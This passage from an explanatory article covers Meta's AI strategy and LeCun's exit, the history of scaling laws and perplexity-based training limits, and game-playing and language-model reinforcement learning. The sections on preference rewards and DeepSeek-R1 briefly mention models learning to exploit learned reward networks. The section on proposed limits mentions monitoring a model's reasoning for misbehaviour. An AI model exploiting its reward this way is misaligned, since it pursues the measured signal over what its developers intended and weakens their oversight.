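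Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the product group, denied that his team had trained the models on test questions. He attributed the uneven results to differences in how cloud services were running the models. LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different tests, The Decoder reported. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* includes both explanations.

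The two men were mostly answering different complaints, so their explanations could both be true. Al-Dahle was explaining why outsiders got worse results from the same model, while LeCun was describing how Meta had chosen which model to test. LeCun did not work in the product group and was leaving to found a company, so he was not a direct or neutral witness. But Meta's own fine print confirms his account for LMArena, a case Al-Dahle's explanation doesn't cover.

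According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". OpenAI and Google were getting better results from the same general approach at the time, so Llama 4 shows that Meta carried out the approach badly and doesn't support LeCun's theory.

### The break in 2025

FAIR was already shrinking when Llama 4 appeared. Joelle Pineau, who had led the lab since 2023, announced in April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May (AP, 2025). *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) quoted some insiders who thought the lab was finished. LeCun rejected this and called the departures a "new beginning" (Fortune, 2025). By then only three of the LLaMA paper's 14 authors remained at Meta. Five had gone to Mistral, a Paris company founded by former Meta researchers that makes competing language models, according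 to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*.

In June Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data for training AI systems. It also hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, now reported to Wang (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). The following month the division got its own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. Gizmodo notes that Meta praised Zhao for a breakthrough in scaling, the approach in which LeCun had publicly lost faith.

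Meta reorganized the division again in August (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*). One part, TBD Lab, held many of the newly hired researchers and took charge of the next large models. FAIR remained as another part. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that most of the cuts were at FAIR and none were at TBD Lab. Wang told staff that the cuts did not signal "any decrease in investment" and that Meta would keep hiring leading AI researchers. The company had promised to invest $72 billion in AI that year, according to Fortune's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (2025), so it could have afforded to keep FAIR at its former size.

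LeCun confirmed on 18 November that he was leaving. In his account at the 2026 talk, Zuckerberg and Bosworth had both backed FAIR's research on world models, which Pineau led until she left. He objected to the new TBD Lab then drawing FAIR into its short-term aims, and to managers starting to talk about restricting what researchers could publish. He said he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth. He was blunter about working under Wang, telling the *Financial Times*, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

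The argument over language models also contributed to LeCun's departure. At a symposium at MIT before he left, he said he had "not been making friends", including at Meta, by predicting that world models would replace language models within three to five years. Marketing AI Institute's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Leaving to Launch Startup Focused on “World Models”* quotes the remark. Meta did not present his departure as a quarrel. It planned a partnership with his new company, AMI Labs, but did not invest in it, according to Smith (2025) in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that Meta might become AMI Labs' first customer, because his work did not compete with Meta's language models.

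### Muse

Zuckerberg's new division helped Meta partly catch up with its rivals. In August 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, followed in the same quarter by a model called Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" (quoted in Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), which implies that no Llama model had ever been among the world's best. In December the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

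More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October. That is a fast start, but having an account doesn't mean using the agent regularly, and Meta could advertise it in apps that billions of people open every day. According to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than those apps do. Meta has also become less open about its models. LeCun had won the argument for releasing Llama 2 openly, but by the summer of 2026 the leading downloadable models were Chinese.

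### Did LeCun hold Meta back?

LeCun's conviction passes the first of the three checks because it was on record before the decisions it might explain. Both his cake talk and his design for world models came before ChatGPT. His conviction also passes the second check, because Meta had the language researchers, the published methods and the money to take another route.

It fails the third, because FAIR did not give up language models to pursue world models. FAIR built OPT and LLaMA while LeCun was chief scientist, and Meta as a whole strongly favoured language models. V-JEPA 2, the main world model that FAIR released in 2025, had 1.2 billion parameters, about one three-hundredth as many as the largest Llama 3. The two kinds of model do different jobs and need not be the same size, but Meta clearly did not bet the company on LeCun's route.

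Some of LeCun's former colleagues evidently believe his scepticism slowed Meta's language models. If so, it must have happened before the product group took over in 2023. Before that, he still directed FAIR's research, and Meta took almost two years to build its own GPT-3. A chief scientist can also hurt a project without forbidding it, because ambitious young researchers notice when their most famous colleague thinks it is a waste of time.

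But the claim about computing power comes from unnamed employees, and the same accounts include other reasons for the shortage. FAIR's two language teams were competing for GPUs. Zuckerberg was also prioritizing the metaverse, his vision of a shared virtual world. He renamed the company after it in 2021 and spent billions on it. In June 2022 Meta moved FAIR into the division that made virtual-reality headsets. OpenAI also got ahead of Google, where no chief scientist campaigned against language models.

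LeCun is even harder to blame for Meta's later record, because he did not run the product group that built Llama 4, the weakest model in the series relative to its rivals. That group had its own leaders and thousands of GPUs. Meta's models improved after Zuckerberg replaced the group's leaders and spent heavily on new researchers. LeCun lost influence in the same months, so the timing alone can't show how much each change contributed.

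The evidence better supports the view that LeCun shaped part of FAIR's research but did not set Meta's strategy. His ideas led FAIR to study world models, and Zuckerberg funded that work alongside Llama for several years. LeCun advised moving more of Meta's money into world models, but when Llama 4 failed, Zuckerberg instead hired people to build a better language model, and most of the job cuts were at FAIR.

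## Experiments on scaling language models

When OpenAI planned GPT-3, it already had a formula for predicting how much better a larger model would perform. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), four months before the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the research, later co-founded Anthropic.

The formula predicts a model's error at guessing the next token, which researchers measure on text they kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each word after the first, then average the results. If the model gave "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4, the negative logarithms are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and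 the error is their average, 1.39. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have an error of 0.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the error. Here it is 4, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain as picking each word from four equally likely options. Researchers also call the error "loss" or "log-perplexity".

### Fitting a curve

In a scaling experiment, researchers train many models of different sizes, plot their errors, fit a curve, and extend it to models they have not built. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the errors fell close to a straight line. With plenty of data, they fitted

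L = (c/N)ᵃ

where L is the error, N is the number of parameters, c is 8.8 × 10¹³ and a is 0.076. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the error by 10 to the power −0.076, or 0.84, so a model with ten times the parameters makes about 16% less error.

Improvement by this formula is slow, since halving the error takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. For computing power the exponent was only 0.050, so halving the error takes about a million times as much. But the improvement was steady across the whole range, so a lab could estimate how much the error would fall before buying the chips. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly.

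"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported that a network's shape mattered little. The error of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers. This supported OpenAI's view that size mattered more than design, at least among transformers.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the curve far outside the range of the original experiments by training eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a 30% fall in error between 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters. Error kept falling along the trend as computing power increased another hundredfold, with only small deviations.

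The paper by Brown and colleagues is better known for showing that GPT-3 could perform a task using examples in its prompt, the text that a model is given to continue. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples, which changed its parameters. A prompt for GPT-3 might contain a few English words with their French translations, then one English word alone. GPT-3 would supply the French without any change to its parameters.

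On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with several dozen. The higher score beat the best earlier system, which had been trained for such questions and could search for documents. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly better than a well-known older model after task-specific training (69.0) but far below the best specially trained system (89.0). On one of the tasks, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance. So examples in the prompt could replace retraining for some purposes, with some loss of accuracy.

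A bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, and OpenAI could not afford to retrain the model. Memorising does not explain the results, at least for arithmetic. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, but when the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 such sums, they found only 17.

### DeepMind corrects the recipe

Kaplan and colleagues had also advised labs on how to divide a computing budget. Their fit implied that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Gopher was consistent with that advice.

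In 2022 DeepMind found that the advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters, varying size and text together. They fitted

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from having a limited model and the third is the extra error from limited text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

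According to the formula, Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind therefore expected its next model, Chinchilla, to do better with a quarter of the parameters and more training text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable error (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
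| Error from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Making Gopher infinitely large would have reduced its loss by only 0.052, because most of its avoidable loss came from too little training text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

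DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as Gopher, so the comparison was close to fair. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.16, and Gopher's was 7.75. That is a difference of 0.08 in log-perplexity, close to the 0.06 that the formula had predicted for different text.

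The exact constants are less certain. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, reconstructed the data from the Chinchilla paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. Their version predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, less than half the original gap, and raises E to 1.82. The new fit still supports roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement with OpenAI to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. These make up a large share of a small model.

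Chinchilla is unusually good evidence for scaling because it came from DeepMind, which had bet mainly on a different approach. It supported OpenAI's view that more computing power would reliably reduce error, but showed that OpenAI had used too much of that power to make models larger and too little to train them on more data. Meta followed the corrected approach with LLaMA.

### What the curves leave open

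These formulas describe a pattern without explaining it. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived a similar curve mathematically for a toy model that predicts each token from only the one before it. They suggest that the curve may arise because a few words in language are very common and a great many are rare. They also note that explanations from first principles are limited even for models this simple, so nothing yet guarantees that a curve will continue beyond the models researchers have tested.

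A larger limitation of Kaplan's formula is that it predicts a model's error but not its abilities. From GPT-3's second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, to the full model, the formula predicts an 18% fall in error. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% between the same two models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in ability come largely from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 6% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 66%. Steady progress on digits then looks like a sudden ability to add. This helps explain the jumps, but to predict them, a forecaster would still need to know how digit accuracy depends on prediction error, and the equivalent for every other skill.

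The other open question is whether enough text exists. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have publicly written the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable tokens, and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. Meta had already used 15 trillion for Llama 3. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. In the original Chinchilla formula, 300 trillion tokens would reduce the error from limited text to about 0.04. If the formula holds at that scale, developers would remove most of the avoidable error before they ran out of text, though Gwern argued that the last small reductions matter most.

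### Did pretraining stop working?

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall". Sutskever gave his reason at a conference that December, saying that computing power kept growing but the data did not, because "we have but one internet".

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to support him. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, solved 87%.

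Outsiders could not settle the argument, because the labs kept their prediction errors secret. Then, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gave the errors of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted lines to these errors for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

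overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to raising the probability of each correct token from 40% to 47%.

The people who reported a slowdown had therefore described OpenAI's models correctly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Errors began to fall again with GPT-5.3. One likely reason for the plateau is that OpenAI had mostly stopped making its models larger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken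 less computation to train than GPT-4.5.

The shape of OpenAI's graph may partly reflect the company's method of measurement. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own computer code, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models learn from more code than older ones did, which would exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokens tend to be longer and so harder to predict, and Mowshowitz notes that the graph may not correct for this. Without a correction, the plateau would look flatter than it was. The change in tokens can't explain the sharp fall in 2026, because it happened two years earlier.

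Anthropic's figures make a pure measurement error less likely. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the curve includes three unreleased models. The latest, from November, had a much lower error than its predecessors and scored well above Anthropic's best public model on a broad measure of ability.

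These results support the belief that better prediction brings new abilities, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of size. Neither lab's curve shows how much computing power each model took, and Raschka wrote that he would love to see OpenAI's graph redrawn to show it. According to 机器之心, McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 300 times as large as GPT-3's, and by the Chinchilla recipe it needs only about 18 trillion tokens, a small part of Epoch AI's estimate of the available text. Much of the recent improvement may therefore have come from better data and training methods, which the original scaling laws held fixed.

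### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support a proposal. He wants developers to agree on limits, set partly by perplexity, and not to train models beyond each limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's checks of a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later.

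The case for perplexity is that it tracks the source of new abilities, so nobody has to guess what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at an error of about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. GPT-3 exposed the same gap between error and ability in 2020. Pachocki treats the gap as a reason for caution, and sets the limit on error because he can measure it.

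The proposal also shows how far OpenAI still holds its original belief. Pachocki describes the other methods in modern AI as mostly "harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a model to predict its data. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, was more doubtful about basing a limit on loss. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two of the drawbacks he sees in using it for a limit. Labs would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, although that method brings its own difficulties in making models behave as intended. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train models.

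Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and those gains can be large. In Lorica's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' scores rise by about 16.6 points a year, so o3's 22-point lead represents more than a year of progress.

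Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted the index scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, plausibly leaving 35% to 75% of the original speed. The results were similar for perplexity on code, web pages and other text, which weakens Ord's objection somewhat. But the data come from a period when labs could improve pretraining freely. Under a limit, they would put more effort into everything else, so progress might slow by less.

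Comparing labs would be difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its error per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total error of 1,300. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.76. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Ivanov made a similar correction.

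Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could be as capable as any other. An inspector would notice a missing letter, but a lab might find less obvious ways to make a strong model look weak.

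## Experiments on reinforcement learning

DeepMind tested its bet on reinforcement learning with a series of game-playing programs. Most worked without some form of human help that earlier programs had, such as hand-designed inputs, records of expert play or the rules of the game.

### Atari

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) describes DQN, a program that played games without the hand-designed visual features earlier programs relied on. DQN took in the last four screens, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and predicted the total future reward for each possible action.

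Training adjusted DQN's estimate of each action's value to match the immediate reward plus the value of the best action on the next screen, with later rewards counting slightly less. For example, if the network values a move to the left at 10, the move scores 1 point, and the best action on the next screen is worth 12, training pushes the estimate from 10 towards 13, or slightly less after the discount. To discover good actions, DQN began by moving at random, and even late in training it still picked one action in ten at random.

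After 10 million frames of training, DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. In 2015 DeepMind extended the test to 49 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%, DQN reached at least 75% on 29 of the games. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN's performance fell sharply when DeepMind switched off experience replay.

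DQN failed completely at Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer must climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring anything. Random moves almost never get that far, so the program had no reward to learn from. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got much better results by starting practice games from moments saved during human play. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on all 57 games of the standard Atari collection to 2020.

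### AlphaGo and the self-play loop

AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with human examples and a search through possible future moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training one network to propose moves and another to estimate who would win. The first network learned to predict experts' moves from about 30 million positions, then improved through self-play. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. Google DeepMind highlights move 37 of the second game, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Reinforcement learning and search had evidently taken AlphaGo beyond the expert play it first learned to imitate.

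AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list the other things they removed: hand-designed inputs, the second network, and the fast random games that Go programs used to judge a position. The program started with random play and repeated this loop:

1. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. It also predicts who will win.
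2. A search plays out 1,600 possible continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that lead to good positions, but also tries moves it has neglected.
3. The program counts how often the search chose each move, turns the counts into new probabilities, and uses them to pick its move.
4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
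5. Training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and the actual result.
6. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, for example, and the search spends 60% of its effort on it, training pushes the 10% towards 60%. The next search then starts from a better guess. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote the error that training reduces as

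(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, p is the network's probability for each move and π is the search's. They also added a small penalty for large parameters.

Later in 2017, DeepMind built AlphaZero without the tricks that worked only for Go, such as rotating and mirroring the board to get eight training examples from one position. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They generated practice games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training.

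| Program | Practice games | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | The AlphaGo that beat Lee | 100, 0, 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89, 0, 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60, 0, 40 |

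AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, which alone might explain much of the 100–0 score. In DeepMind's tests, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. By the usual formula, a player with a 1,200-point advantage wins about 999 games in 1,000.

Two other comparisons isolate the effect of human data better. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design solely to predict human moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero and was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero became stronger within a day.

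Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching ahead through possible moves. Its rating was 5,185 with search but 3,055 when it simply played the network's first choice, slightly below the rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

Chess players objected that DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish against AlphaZero by giving it little memory and a fixed minute per move. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. A more important limitation for AGI is that DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so a network that had mastered chess could not play shogi, even though the learning method was general.

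### MuZero

AlphaZero's search also depended on a perfect simulator. The rules of Go determine exactly which position follows each move, but nobody can write down such rules for a kitchen or a company. MuZero learned a model to use in place of the simulator. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to turn the board or screen into an internal summary and to predict how an action would change that summary. From each summary it predicted the reward, the best next move and the likely outcome, without having to reproduce the board or screen. LeCun's JEPA also predicts a summary, but MuZero's summary only had to contain what helped it choose actions.

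MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, after 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A version that reused old experience scored 731% after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. More search kept improving MuZero's play in Go, but in Atari the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that MuZero's learned model was less accurate for Atari.

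MuZero still learned from a clear score and could replay each game as often as needed. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, so learning the rules was not enough to find a first reward.

### Harder games and many tasks

For StarCraft II, DeepMind returned to human data. Players gather resources, build an army and fight on a map they can see only in part, and a win can take thousands of actions. Random actions almost never produce a useful army, so AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, which made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of its own versions, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. By late 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of players. A version that trained without human games was far weaker. OpenAI Five had not used human games, but it relied on extra rewards and some hand-written rules.

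In 2022 DeepMind addressed the lack of transfer between tasks with Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and on more than 450 of them it reached at least half of an expert's score.

DeepMind's Gato learned by imitation. It learned to predict the next action in recordings, many of them produced by specialised reinforcement learning agents, much as a language model predicts the next token. DeepMind left the Atari game Boxing out of the initial training and taught it to Gato afterwards. The model trained on all the other tasks learned Boxing no better than one starting from scratch, and DeepMind suspected that the game looked too different from the rest of the data. Gato showed that one network could store many skills, but it gave much weaker evidence that learning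 one skill helped it learn another.

### Rewards for language models

The preference method that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT came from a 2017 project with DeepMind on tasks without a score. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. They trained one network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for another network, which controlled the robot. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make.

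In 2022 OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, trained partly by reinforcement learning, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. But the reward was only a network's prediction of what people would like, and a model could learn to exploit that network's errors.

Verifiable rewards reduce this problem. Of the systems trained with them, DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest to AlphaZero. It combines AlphaZero's algorithm with a language model and uses the proof language Lean to check whether each step is valid, just as the rules of Go determine what each of AlphaZero's moves does.

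At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, which is silver medal standard and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including one that only five contestants solved. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had nine hours for all six. AlphaProof kept learning during the test by practising on variations of each contest problem.

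OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in ordinary language. It wrote a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI tested it on the AIME, an American math contest for strong school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74%, or 83% when OpenAI used its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. Scores rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. OpenAI did not publish its training method, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each part of the method contributed.

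### One training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters. To make R1-Zero, they skipped the usual stage of showing the model worked examples and went directly to reinforcement learning. One training step went as follows:

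1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning before each answer.
2. A program rewarded answers for being correct and for following the required format. It checked mathematics against known answers and ran tests on computer code.
3. For each answer, the program calculated how much better or worse its reward was than the average for the same question.
4. Training made the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse answers less likely, with limits on how far the model could change at once.

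The score in step 3 is

A = (r − m)/s

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the 16 answers. Leaving aside the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing about solving that question.

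After 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it was not explicitly rewarded for doing so. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. DeepSeek fixed this in R1, the version for general use, by adding thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training. After the first of these stages, the AIME score dropped to 59.0%, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

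R1-Zero shows that a language model can learn to reason at length without a special set of human demonstrations. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can work without human data, since the base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this text let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

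The gains also depended on being able to check answers easily. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's earlier model. For tasks such as writing, a neural network had to score the answers. DeepSeek used these scores as rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training because longer training could teach the model to exploit them.

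### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Training may have taught R1-Zero to solve problems that its base model couldn't, or it may have made the model reliably solve problems that the base model already solved occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

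A hypothetical example shows why the number of attempts matters. Before training, a model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 60% of the time but never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model would solve only A.

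Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

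Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers took 25 very hard school mathematics problems and read all of the base model's solutions that reached the right answer. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution was soundly reasoned. Programs that pass a full set of software tests are also unlikely to be guesses. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its own base model however many attempts both had, which suggests that learning from a stronger model could add abilities that reinforcement learning had not.

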